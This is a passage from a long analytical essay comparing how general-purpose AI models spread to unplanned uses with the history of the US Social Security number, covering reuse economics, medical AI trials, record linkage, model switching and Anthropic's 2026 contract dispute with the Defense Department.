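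In other cases, developers introduced the new use themselves. OpenAI reported in August that the share of messages that involved making, analysing or finding media rose to 7.8 per cent after it released a new image tool, ChatGPT Images 2.0, in April 2026. The share passed 10 per cent in Brazil and Colombia. Anthropic built Claude Code for programmers, and its growth has helped to shift Claude's use from conversations towards long tasks that the model carries out with little supervision. The most common uses, such as writing and looking things up, never needed later authorisation because developers had offered their products for them from the start.

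The SSN's history was just as mixed. The card's wording changed after the tax decision, but Roosevelt's order came long before agencies acted on it. Model developers may likewise approve an unplanned use later, and health is so far the only one of the three civilian fields where a product clearly followed such use.

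## Why organisations reuse a tool that fits badly

Organisations often want to reuse a tool for a new job that it does poorly. The 1973 federal committee on personal records saw this with the Social Security number, whose use was growing even where people recognised its limitations. Easy reuse, the first possible driver, can explain why. An organisation will accept a poor tool if it is cheaper or easier to use than the alternatives, and the organisation has little reason to consider the burdens that fall on other people.

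### Whose mistakes count

One can write the choice as an inequality. An adopter reuses the existing tool if

R + sE < B

Here R is the cost of putting the tool to the new use, B is the cost of building a better tool, and E is the cost of the extra mistakes the reused tool will cause compared with the better one. The adopter bears a share s of E. Economists call the rest, which falls on other people, an externality. Reuse is worthwhile for everyone affected as a group only if R + E < B.

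Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital could add SSNs to its patient files for $20,000 or design and issue its own patient numbers for $100,000. Over the years, using SSNs would cause $200,000 worth of extra mix-ups, such as test results in the wrong person's file. The hospital would pay a quarter of that, and patients and their insurers would pay the rest. SSNs would therefore cost the hospital $70,000 in total, so it chooses them over its own numbers. Including what patients and insurers pay, that choice costs $220,000, more than twice as much as the alternative. The hospital would choose its own numbers only if it had to pay more than 40 per cent of the cost of the mix-ups.

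Few organisations do this calculation, and E is usually a guess. An adopter may also be unable to build a better tool, and so be choosing between the existing tool, a human expert and doing nothing. B is then the cost of the cheapest acceptable alternative.

Even in this rough form, the inequality fits both the SSN's slow early spread and its faster spread later. For federal agencies that already had working numbering systems in 1943, B was close to zero and R was large. R fell later, when they were moving their files to computers anyway. An organisation that had never numbered anyone could avoid most of B by asking people for the SSN they already had.

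### Eight criteria for a universal identifier

In *The Social Security Number as a Standard Universal Identifier*, the committee listed eight criteria that a label would have to meet to distinguish every person from all others, and judged the SSN against each.

| Criterion | What it requires | The SSN in 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | One label for each person, and one person for each label | Not met: more than 4.2 million people had two or more numbers, and some people shared one |
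| Permanence | The label stays the same for life | Met in almost all cases |
| Ubiquity | Everyone who needs identifying has one | Nearly met for adults, but not for children |
| Availability | Anyone who needs the label can get or verify it, and people can quickly recover a lost one | Partly met: the Social Security Administration verified numbers only for some users, and recovery took time |
| Indispensability | Rewards or penalties lead people to remember the label and report it correctly | Increasingly met, though some people had reasons to omit or falsify it |
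| Arbitrariness | The label contains no information | Not fully met: the number revealed the state that issued it |
| Brevity | The label is as short as possible | Not met: six letters and digits could have numbered 500 million people |
| Reliability | A built-in feature exposes copying errors | Not met: the number had no such feature |

The committee concluded that the SSN only approximated a universal identifier. It thought the dangers of any universal identifier far outweighed the benefits without new legal safeguards, so it was not asking for a better one. The scores therefore measure how well the number suited the purpose organisations were using it for. They don't measure whether any identifier should have been used for that purpose.

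Several of these defects had mattered much less in the pension scheme. One was the lack of a check digit, an extra digit calculated from the others, which many numbering systems include to catch errors. In the committee's example, a clerk multiplies the first digit of 1463 by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3 and the fourth by 4, then adds the results to get 39. The clerk then adds the digits of 39 to get 12, and the digits of 12 to get 3, so the full number is 14633. If someone swaps two digits and writes 14363, the same calculation on 1436 gives 6, which doesn't match the final 3 and so reveals the mistake.

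The Social Security Board left a check digit out of the number because the machines of the 1930s could not handle one and manual checking would have taken too long. By 1973 the Social Security Administration had developed other ways of finding errors and no longer wanted one. Employers also reported each worker's name with the number, so staff could compare the two. An outside organisation that copied the number into its own files did not get the agency's methods for finding errors. By the end of 2008 the agency had issued about 450 million of nearly a billion possible numbers, so a random nine-digit number had almost an even chance of having been issued to somebody.

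Some workers got more than one Social Security number because they thought they needed a new one for each job, had lost their cards, or believed that having more numbers was better. The Social Security Administration could deal with this by linking a worker's accounts. According to *The Story of the Social Security Number*, by December 2007 it had linked the records of more than 4.7 million people with multiple numbers, about 93 per cent of whom had only two. A bank or hospital without access to these links could easily treat one person as two.

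The opposite mistake, in which two people use the same number, was much rarer, but the committee considered it more serious. The Privacy Protection Study Commission's *Personal Privacy in an Information Society* (1977) gives the example of a son who starts work and uses his father's number because he does not understand the system.

For decades the agency also issued numbers without asking for proof of identity. In April 1974 it began requiring evidence from foreign-born applicants and from anyone aged 18 or over, and in May 1978 it extended the rule to everyone applying for a first number. By then the tax authority, the banks and the armed forces had built their systems on numbers the agency had issued without checking identities.

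### The number in the wallet

In 1938 the E. H. Ferree company of Lockport, New York, put a sample Social Security card in its wallets to show that a real one would fit. The company's vice president, Douglas Patterson, thought it would be clever to use the actual number of his secretary, Hilda Schrader Whitcher. The sample was half the size of a real card, printed in red, with "specimen" across its face, according to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Cards Issued by Woolworth*. Woolworth and other department stores sold the wallet across the country, and many buyers adopted the number as their own. In 1943, the peak year, 5,755 people were using it.

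The agency cancelled the number, gave Whitcher a new one and told the public to stop using the old one. When the tax authority began requiring SSNs on returns in the 1960s, 39 taxpayers gave Whitcher's old number. Twelve people were using it as late as 1977. According to the agency's web page, over 40,000 people reported the number as theirs, but its later history refers to 40,000 incorrect earnings reports. The second version is more plausible, because the same worker's wages would have appeared under the number in repeated reports.

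The wallet company had used a real number because it was at hand, and other people dealt with the consequences. Agency staff had to reassign the wages to the right accounts, and the FBI visited Whitcher. But an invented number might not have prevented the trouble. The Social Security Board printed one on the cover of a pamphlet in 1940, and in 1962 a woman in Provo, Utah, showed her copy to prove the number was hers.

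Staff could repair the wage records because the reports also included names. An organisation that relied on the number alone might have merged the files of thousands of unrelated people.

### From identifier to authenticator

An identifier picks out a person or record, and an authenticator confirms that a person is who they claim to be. The Privacy Protection Study Commission illustrated the difference with a bank customer called Arthur Klein. He gives his name to identify himself, then his account number, which the bank checks against its list to confirm his claim. If the bank computerises its files, a clerk can find the right record from the account number alone. The account number then becomes the identifier, and the bank may need something else, such as Klein's address, to confirm who he is.

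A company can use a number either to find a person's file or to verify their identity, but it cannot safely use the same number for both at once. If it looks up a caller's file by SSN and then accepts the number as proof of identity, it has confirmed only that the caller knows the number.

The two jobs also conflict. An identifier becomes more useful as more organisations hold it, because they can use it to refer to the same person, but an authenticator is useful only while few people know it. Once an American had given the number to an employer, a bank, a hospital and an insurer, staff at all four could look it up, and so could anyone who broke into their files.

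The Commission found in 1977 that people seldom used their SSN to identify themselves and more often used it to confirm who they were, for example when cashing a cheque. This saved shops and lenders from issuing passwords or inspecting documents, because customers already knew the number. A lender that accepts an impostor may lose the money, which gives it some reason to be careful. But the person whose number the impostor used may have to dispute the debt and repair a credit record, and the lender bears none of that burden.

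People can replace a leaked bank PIN, but the Social Security Administration replaces an SSN only in rare cases, such as serious misuse or a threat to the holder's life, and advises people to treat a new number as a last resort. The holder's records with employers and government agencies remain under the old number.

### Predictable numbers and stolen identities

*Predicting Social Security numbers from public data* (Acquisti and Gross, 2009) showed that an outsider could sometimes work out a person's number without seeing it. The Social Security Administration had assigned numbers in a regular order within each state. Once parents began requesting them when registering births, a person's number followed closely from their state and date of birth. Acquisti and Gross found the pattern in a public file of dead people's numbers and tested their predictions on more than half a million of those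 records.

In "Predicting Social Security Numbers from Public Data" (2009), Alessandro Acquisti and Ralph Gross guessed the first five digits correctly on the first try for 7 per cent of people born between 1973 and 1988 and 44 per cent of those born between 1989 and 2003. They found the whole number within 1,000 guesses for 8.5 per cent of the younger group. Two measures intended partly to prevent fraud had helped them: the Social Security Administration's public file of dead people's numbers, which was meant in part to expose anyone using those numbers, and its system of registration at birth.

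The Social Security Administration called the suggestion that Acquisti had cracked a code "a dramatic exaggeration", but said it was already developing a system to assign numbers at random, according to Discover's *Researchers Guess Social Security Numbers From Public Data*. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *Social Security Numbers are Not Random* (2009) that the numbers were already not secret, and that a thief who wanted a million of them would do better to break into a database. He was probably right about thieves, but his objection strengthens the case against using the number as proof of identity. Random assignment could not solve that problem, because it would leave every existing number unchanged.

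Surveys of identity theft cover much more than crimes involving SSNs. In the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Victims of Identity Theft, 2021* (2023), 23.9 million people, or 9 per cent of US residents, reported being victims, with losses of $16.4 billion. Most had an existing account misused, such as a credit card, for which a thief may not need an SSN. Knowing someone's SSN is likely to help most in opening new accounts in their name, which happened to only 0.6 per cent of residents.

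Javelin Strategy & Research's *Fraud Losses Stabilize, But AI-Driven Threats Are Eroding Trust* (2026) summarises a more recent survey, sponsored by credit and payments companies. Javelin put identity fraud in 2025 at $27.3 billion and 18 million victims. New-account fraud made up $7 billion of that and affected 5.4 million people, 31 per cent more than in 2024. Neither survey's published figures show how often the criminals used an SSN, so they don't measure the cost of treating the number as a secret. But Javelin attributes the rise in new-account fraud partly to weak identity checks and companies' efforts to make accounts easier to open. Those companies save a little on every honest customer, but when a check fails, some of the cost falls on people who never applied for an account.

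### Tested for one use and relied on for another

Reusing a general-purpose model is even easier than reusing the Social Security number. An employee with a chat product can put it to a new use by typing a different request. Building a specialised system takes time, money and expertise, and so does testing the model properly for the new use. Organisations may therefore rely on evidence from a different use. For instance, they may assume that a model that passes medical licensing exams can advise patients well, even though a worried patient may leave out symptoms that an exam question would include.

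Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much this difference matters. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illnesses and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and people in the fourth used whatever they normally would, most often a search engine or a trusted website.

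The models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases when the researchers gave them the full scenarios directly, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent. The control group did better than these users, with 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The models were worse at choosing what to do, getting 56.3 per cent right on their own. People using them got fewer than 44.2 per cent right, about the same as the control group.

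Information was lost at two points in the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, partly because people had not told them enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete. People then often failed to pick the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34 per cent were correct. The models could also be inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

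Scores on exam questions about the same conditions did not predict these failures. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions while fewer than 20 per cent of the people using it succeeded. Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with a language model playing the patient, a cheaper way to imitate real use. The simulated patients did better than the people, and their success at naming conditions in each scenario was unrelated to the people's.

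One important limit of the experiment is that the participants were imagining an illness, so they had less reason to be thorough than someone in pain. Another is that the models date from 2024. The researchers expected newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks but did not know whether people using them would benefit.

### Good advice in a Kenyan clinic

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of a language model in actual care, at 16 clinics in Kenya between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without the model, which was built into the patient record system. The trial included 9,691 of their patients.

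Expert reviewers rated the notes of officers who had the model more highly. These officers' odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times those of the other officers, and they also did better on treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the model group and 2.0 per cent in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the result slightly favoured the model but was compatible with no effect. Agweyu and colleagues concluded that any benefit was probably modest.

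As in the British experiment, people did not act on much of the model's advice. The reviewers examined 1,000 cases in which the model had raised a serious alert, and rated its output as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in about 92 per cent of them. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of cases and partly in 57.3 per cent. The reviewers judged the officers' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified in 71.6 per cent of cases.

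The trial also shows why an adopter might skip this sort of test. The model cost $0.04 per patient, or about $190 for all 4,693 patients in the group's main analysis. Testing whether it helped took 12 weeks, more than a hundred clinical officers and panels of experts. The trial was still too small to detect rare harms. The researchers estimated that detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients.

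### Other fields and other people's mistakes

Coding has a gap like the one in medicine. *RealSWE* (2026) tested seven coding models on the detailed problem descriptions of a standard benchmark and on the sparser requests that real users write. All seven solved fewer tasks with the realistic requests, and their scores fell by similar proportions. The models included recent ones such as Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the gap is not limited to models from 2024.

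*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) calls one cause of such gaps "proxy displacement", which happens when people treat something easy to measure as if it were the thing they care about. People can treat a model's exam score as proof that it gives useful medical advice, much as organisations treated knowing a Social Security number as proof of identity. In both cases, the proxy is much easier to check than the real thing.

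The parallel with the SSN is closer for some adopters than for others. A person who asks a model about her own chest pain bears most of the consequences herself, so s is close to 1 and she has a strong reason to care about mistakes. If she relies on a poor answer, it is probably because she misjudged E. One participant in Bean and colleagues' experiment explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

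The housing charity that ranks job applicants is more like the lender that accepts an SSN as proof of identity. It already pays for the assistant, so R is tiny. If the assistant wrongly leaves a strong candidate off its shortlist of ten, she bears most of the loss. The charity also loses a good employee, but it may never find out, so that loss is unlikely to change its decision.

### Models can grow into a use

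The SSN never became better at proving identity, although the Social Security Administration made it a more accurate identifier by checking applicants, screening better for duplicates and issuing cards that are harder to counterfeit. The number became less secret over time, and nobody could upgrade the numbers already in other organisations' files.

Developers, by contrast, keep replacing their models with better ones. A better model reduces E in the inequality, including the part that falls on other people. If E becomes small enough, reuse makes sense for everyone, not just the adopter. A use that was a poor fit last year may therefore be sound now, and organisations that adopt it would no longer be passing the harm from a bad tool on to others. These improvements weaken the precedent as a forecast of harm more than as a forecast of spread, because adopters are even more willing to reuse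 better models.

AI seems to have become more useful to software developers, but the improvement is hard to measure. METR (2026) found that in early 2025 developers took 19 per cent longer over their tasks when they used AI. By early 2026 it thought that AI was probably helping developers more, but it called its new data "only very weak evidence" of how much. This was partly because lower pay had changed who took part, and because some developers were running several AI agents at once, which made their time hard to measure.

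People's own estimates are higher. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents typically thought AI tools had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

Better models may also close the gaps that Bean and colleagues found. Doctors ask questions because patients don't know which symptoms matter, and a model could do the same. But a model could improve at answering complete questions without getting better at noticing incomplete ones, so higher exam scores would not show that the gaps had closed.

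### Evidence that a use has become sound

Suppose a health service wants to know whether people can now rely on a chat product when deciding whether to call an ambulance. It could repeat Bean and colleagues' experiment with the current model, members of the public and a control group free to search the web. If the people using the model chose the right level of care more often than the control group, and didn't leave serious cases at home more often, the service could move on to testing with real patients under supervision.

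An artificial test can make a model look worse than it is, just as an exam can make it look better. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six newer models on 17 scenarios, partly repeating an earlier study in which models had underestimated how urgently patients needed care. It found that the measured failure rate depended on the format of the test as well as on the model.

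The right outcome to measure depends on the field. For tenants who ask about an eviction, it is whether they meet their deadlines and keep their homes, rather than whether a lawyer likes the model's answers. The charity could give a random sample of rejected applications to an experienced recruiter who has not seen the ranking, and count how many he would have put forward. This would reveal mistakes that harm applicants, which the charity otherwise has no reason to look for.

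The evidence also has to concern a model that people still use. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) describes a gap that widened between 2023 and 2026. Bean and colleagues, for instance, finished collecting their data in October 2024 and published the results almost 16 months later. An adopter who waits for published trials may reject a use that has become sound, while one who assumes that the newest model is good enough has no evidence for it. Keeping the scenarios from a trial and rerunning a smaller version with real users whenever the developer replaces the model would take far less work than starting again.

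## Linked records and the cost of switching

The reuse inequality assumes that each adopter chooses independently. But an organisation that began using the SSN in 1970 got more from it than one that began in 1940, because by then many other organisations had the same number in their files. Each new use made the next one more valuable and the number harder to give up.

### Forty-five joins from ten files

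In an example from the Privacy Protection Study Commission, a bank tells the tax authority how much interest it has paid Arthur Klein. The authority has records on 100 people with that name, but if the bank includes his taxpayer number, a computer can find the right record by comparing nine digits.

Programmers call this kind of matching a join and the shared label a key. If n files share a key, each can be joined to n − 1 others, which gives n(n − 1)/2 possible joins because each join involves two files. Ten files give 45 and a hundred give 4,950. An organisation that adds the eleventh file gains 10 possible joins, while one that adds the 101st gains 100 for the same effort. Each organisation already using the number gains one without doing anything.

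Most of these joins would be useless. A library, for example, has little use for a stockbroker's records. But if only one join in 50 were useful, ten files would yield about one useful join and a hundred files would yield 99.

A common key also saves work, because each organisation only has to collect the number instead of finding a separate way to match each pair of files. The Commission thought the need for labels known to both sides of an exchange was "one important reason" why a few labels, including the SSN, had become so common.

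### Linkage without the number

Yet the Commission saw the SSN as only "a surrogate for the problem of record linkage, exchange, and consolidation". People objected to the number because they feared that organisations would pool information about them, but organisations could do that without it.

The National Driver Register, which told states about drivers who had lost their licences, had 5.77 million records and received 94,000 inquiries a day. It first looked for records with the same name and date of birth, then compared sex, height, weight and eye colour. This produced 3,500 possible matches a day, and the Register sent the states 900 probable ones. TRW Credit Data, a credit bureau with about 50 million records, matched people mainly by details such as name, address, postcode and age.

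Both systems linked records on a large scale without relying on the SSN, though the Register used it in some cases to tell similar drivers apart. The Register also found about 2,600 possible matches a day that it did not send on, and it would probably have had much less sorting to do if every driver had supplied the number. The Commission gave no error rates for either system and said only that such methods were "entirely adequate in many situations".

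The surrogate argument weakens the claim that the number itself caused the harm. Suppose a landlord turns someone away because of an old debt in the files of TRW, a credit bureau. TRW could have linked the debt to that person by name and address, so the number was not a necessary cause, though it made such links easier and therefore probably more common. Identity theft is different because much of the harm came from companies accepting the number as proof of identity, which they didn't need to do to link records.

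Linkage can still explain why the Social Security number spread, because an organisation with two ways to link files will usually choose the cheaper one.

### Linkage by language model

Palakodety argued in 2025 that AI makes it much easier to link people's records. He calls lifelong identifiers such as the SSN "universal join keys". AI tools can now extract them from scanned and handwritten forms, and can link records even when the identifiers are partial or redacted. He proposes giving each service a different identifier for the same person, so that two leaked files would have no key in common.

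But that remedy achieves less as AI gets better at linking records without a shared identifier. A hospital letter with a random number at the top may still give the patient's age, town and illness. Palakodety accepts that AI can connect even an identifier used by only one service to a permanent one, so he wants several protections at once. However, those protections apply mainly to identifiers, not to the other details in the letter.

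Older intelligence tools joined datasets on a shared detail, such as a name or telephone number, according to *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, a Just Security essay on the US military's purchases of personal data. Language models can also identify people from the content and style of their writing. In studies the essay cites, AI agents matched pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and identified some participants in a set of redacted interviews.

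Identifying some participants is enough to harm them, but a pension agency needs to find the right record nearly every time. Just Security also cites a study in which five language models overestimated the probability that their answers were correct by 20 to 60 per cent. An official who trusted such a model could put the wrong person on a watchlist.

Linking records therefore gives agencies with large files a reason to use models in a new way. But the benefit comes from the files they hold, and would be the same even if no other organisation used the model.

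### Whether models have a shared key

Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise discharge letters, and a court later uses the same model to summarise witness statements. The court can't see the letters, and the hospital's use of the model doesn't improve the court's summaries. A hundred organisations could use the model this way without linking any of their records.

The hospital's use might help the court indirectly if the developer trained its next model on the hospital's data. But AI companies generally do not train on business customers' data, according to *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026). The paper suggests that consumer subscriptions may matter more for improving models, so ordinary chat users are more likely than the hospital to help the court.

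A single person's account does contain something like a shared key. If a chat product stores a question about a bad knee in March, it can suggest flat routes when the same person plans a walking holiday in June. A personal agent can also link separate accounts, for example by finding a hospital appointment in someone's email and moving a conflicting meeting in their calendar. Ten connected accounts make 45 such pairs, just as ten sets of records linked by SSN would, so each connection makes the next more useful.

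Each of these links involves one person's information, and that person has usually agreed to it, whereas organisations used the SSN to link files about nearly everyone, generally without their knowledge. A developer can also keep some information separate, as OpenAI does with conversations in ChatGPT Health. The information is linked through the user's account rather than the model, so the developer can replace the model and leave the stored memories and connections in place.

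An organisation's earlier uses of a model also make later ones easier. Once a firm has signed a contract, checked the security and connected a model to its documents for the sales team, it can extend the model to the personnel department for much less. Staff who have learned to write good requests for one task can apply that skill to another. The housing charity's drift from tidying letters to ranking applicants began this way, with a tool the personnel officer already had open.

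Shared tools and staff habits make the next use easier, but they don't link any records. This benefit also stays mostly within one organisation, although people take their habits with them when they change jobs.

### Taking the number off Medicare cards

Lock-in occurs when switching to a better tool would cost users more than they would gain. With the SSN, much of that cost was fixed. The Commission observed that an agency would pay about the same whether a few people or everyone refused to give their numbers, because its computers would have to handle a different label either way.

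Medicare eventually moved away from the SSN. Its cards had shown a claim number that combined an SSN with a short code. Doctors billed with this number, and state health programmes and the Social Security Administration used it to exchange records with Medicare. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, published its first study of a replacement in 2006. In 2011 it estimated that each of three options would cost more than $800 million, but GAO's *Medicare* (2012), a review by Congress's audit office, questioned whether the estimates were reliable. A Medicare official, Trenkle (2012), testified that moving to a new identifier would be "a task of enormous complexity and cost".

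By 2013 CMS had reduced its estimates to $255 million and $317 million for two options. A new identifier could affect 72 of its more than 200 computer systems, according to GAO's *Medicare Information Technology* (2013), but changes to CMS's own systems accounted for only 10 to 20 per cent of the estimated cost. Of eight state health programmes whose estimates GAO examined, one expected no extra work because its system could already update identifiers, while another expected more than 58,000 hours. CMS officials told GAO that the agency's leaders had not directed them to start the work.

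In April 2015 Congress banned SSNs from Medicare cards and provided $320 million over four years for the change, as The New York Times reported. The Social Security Administration's *House Passes H.R. 2, Medicare Access and CHIP Reauthorization Act of 2015* (2015) lists $219 million for CMS, $98 million for the Social Security Administration and $3 million for the board that runs railway workers' pensions.

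CMS sent out more than 61 million new Medicare cards in nine months and finished three months before the April 2019 deadline, according to The HIPAA Journal's *CMS Completes Rollout of New Medicare Cards 3 Months Ahead of Schedule*. Each card has a randomly generated identifier, which CMS can change if someone steals it. During a 21-month transition, doctors could bill with either the old number or the new one. By early December 2019 they were using the new one for 86 per cent of claims, according to CMS's *Medicare HETS 270/271* (2019). In another bulletin in the series, dated 17 December, CMS warned that it would reject claims with the old number from 1 January, with a few exceptions.

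The $320 million that three federal agencies budgeted works out at about $5 a card. The final cost may have been different, and the budget leaves out whatever doctors spent changing their own systems.

CMS retired the old number more than 13 years after the first study, but less than five years after the law. The lock-in therefore came partly from a lack of motive, since CMS would have to pay for the change while its patients bore most of the risk of identity theft. Other agencies had chosen a cheaper option. Between 2004 and 2011, the Defense Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs replaced nearly 18 million cards that had SSNs printed on them, but they moved the numbers into bar codes and magnetic stripes and kept using them.

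### Changing models

A company can change its model without asking anyone else to change theirs, but the work is often harder than expected. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous year, 47 per cent of their companies had replaced the model inside a working application. Of these, only 13 per cent said the change took almost no effort. Seventy per cent needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36 per cent needed more than a month. In 45 per cent of cases, performance fell and the company had to rework the software around the new model or go back to the old one.

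Engineers write instructions and tests to suit one model, and another model may respond to them differently. Fine-tuning, or training a model further on a company's own examples, makes switching harder because the company has to repeat it for each new model. Marshall says PayPal now fine-tunes less, partly for that reason. The survey may also understate the difficulty, since some companies that kept their old model may have done so because switching looked too hard.

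Still, a month of engineering at one company is small compared with the Medicare change, which involved about 1.5 million doctors, hospitals and other providers. Many companies also use several suppliers. Messer (2026), in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, reports that the share of enterprises using three or more families of models rose from 68 to 81 per cent. But a company with three suppliers could find it hard to replace one of them in an application built around it.

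Individuals seem to leave AI providers more easily. Egan and colleagues studied card payments by 174 million American consumers up to April 2026 and found that the major providers kept only 20 to 45 per cent of their paying customers from one year to the next. Switching rose around major model releases. The data exclude free accounts and business customers, so someone who stopped paying for ChatGPT but kept using the free version would count as lost.

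CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*, by contrast, reports PNC Bank data that show little turnover and subscriptions "getting stickier". Retention may have been rising from a low level, but the two accounts are hard to reconcile fully.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a survey of 170 active users, 82.4 per cent of whom used at least two AI assistants. The respondents were more technically minded than most people, and using a second assistant does not mean they had left the first. But people who use several assistants divide their history between accounts, so each account has less of the stored memory that would make it hard to leave.

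Some people stay with a model or provider even when they could easily switch. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that when a new version of Claude appeared, its users came mainly from older versions of Claude. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compared requests for popular open-weight models on hosted services and found that the older DeepSeek-V3 and R1 together received 32 per cent, against about 25 per cent for the newer DeepSeek-V3.2. Users may have stayed with the older models because switching takes effort, or simply because they were satisfied with a model that already worked.

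### When OpenAI retires a model

The developer of a hosted model can force users to switch by withdrawing it. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. 量子位, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that some users were still campaigning for its return eight months later. On 7 October, one of them proposed that OpenAI publish the weights of its retired models, without the training data or methods. People could then run GPT-4o themselves, and OpenAI could not withdraw it again.

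Businesses had kept access to GPT-4o through the API, but on 23 October OpenAI shut off the oldest version of that model there. The same day it shut off old versions of GPT-4 and o1, and companies whose software relied on them had to choose another model (Batista, 2026, *Fim de uma era*). Customers also lost the versions they had fine-tuned, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026). In November OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6, and some users complained that its replacement, GPT-6.2, was worse; one called the change "painful" (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

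The complaints show that some people are strongly attached to particular models, but not how many. That attachment counted for little, since OpenAI went ahead anyway. Unlike organisations that had copied the SSN into their files, users of a hosted model can't stay locked in to a version after its developer shuts it down.

### Uses that outlast their models

However, the argument from precedent is about uses, and a use can continue after the model changes. If the charity's supplier replaced its model, the personnel officer would still get a list of ten applicants, perhaps with different names. The charity would find it harder to give up the ranking if it no longer set aside time for anyone to read 200 applications. Similarly, a lawyer who had lost the ability to review contracts unaided could change suppliers every month and still depend on AI.

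This would be lock-in to the practice of using a model. Studies of switching don't measure it because they track which models people use, not whether people could manage without one. The experiment in which ChatGPT users gave up AI for up to two weeks offers a little evidence that individuals can stop. An organisation that has reassigned its staff may find it harder to stop.

Linkage is therefore a weak parallel between the SSN and models. It works similarly within personal accounts, but there is no sign that one organisation's use of a model makes another organisation's use more valuable, as happened with shared numbers. Lock-in to a particular model exists but is usually modest. Lock-in to a practice is also plausible, though nobody seems to have measured it.

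Easy switching could even help an unauthorised use to spread. If a developer forbids the use, an adopter may need only a few weeks' work to move to a rival with looser rules, so that refusal may not end the use.

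## Governments that extend or demand a use

The federal government did more than anyone else to spread the SSN. Presidents and departments ordered its use, Congress wrote it into tax and banking law, and many federal benefits came to require one. The closest case involving a general-purpose model is a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

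### Permitting, pressing and requiring

A government permits a use when it removes a legal obstacle and leaves the decision to others. The Tax Reform Act of 1976 did this by letting states put SSNs in their driving licence files. A government requires a use when refusing breaks the law, as when banks had to collect customers' numbers from 1970. It can also press for a use by keeping refusal legal but making it expensive. Parents could leave a child's number off their tax return if they gave up the tax credit, and Michigan could have stopped collecting licence applicants' numbers if it gave up federal money for its child support programme.

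A government only needs to pressure those who can refuse. With the SSN, those were states, parents and others who adopted or held the number. The Social Security Board could not refuse because it was part of the government. With Claude, the government pressured the issuer, a private company whose contract ruled out some things the government might want to do. Ordinary people have faced no similar pressure, since no federal law requires anyone to use a language model to open a bank account or claim a tax credit.

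### The two uses Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Defense Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. From March 2025 the department used special versions called Claude Gov through Anthropic's partner companies.

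The terms for Claude Gov were looser than Anthropic's public usage policy. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system rather than a person directs the use of deadly force.

Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract, because it could not see what the department asked Claude Gov to do and could not alter or shut down a model already running on the department's systems. It lacked the control a developer usually has over a hosted model, even though Claude Gov was not open-weight.

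In autumn 2025 the Defense Department and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum that required an "any lawful use" provision in every contract through which the department buys AI services.

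Anthropic gave different reasons for the two refusals. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, the company argued that AI allowed things that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. A better model could resolve the concern about reliability, but it would strengthen the objection to surveillance because it could watch more people at less cost.

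Lin's order describes no plan by the department to use Claude for either purpose. The dispute was about who could rule them out.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the two threats were inconsistent, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

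Anthropic refused on 26 February. It had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

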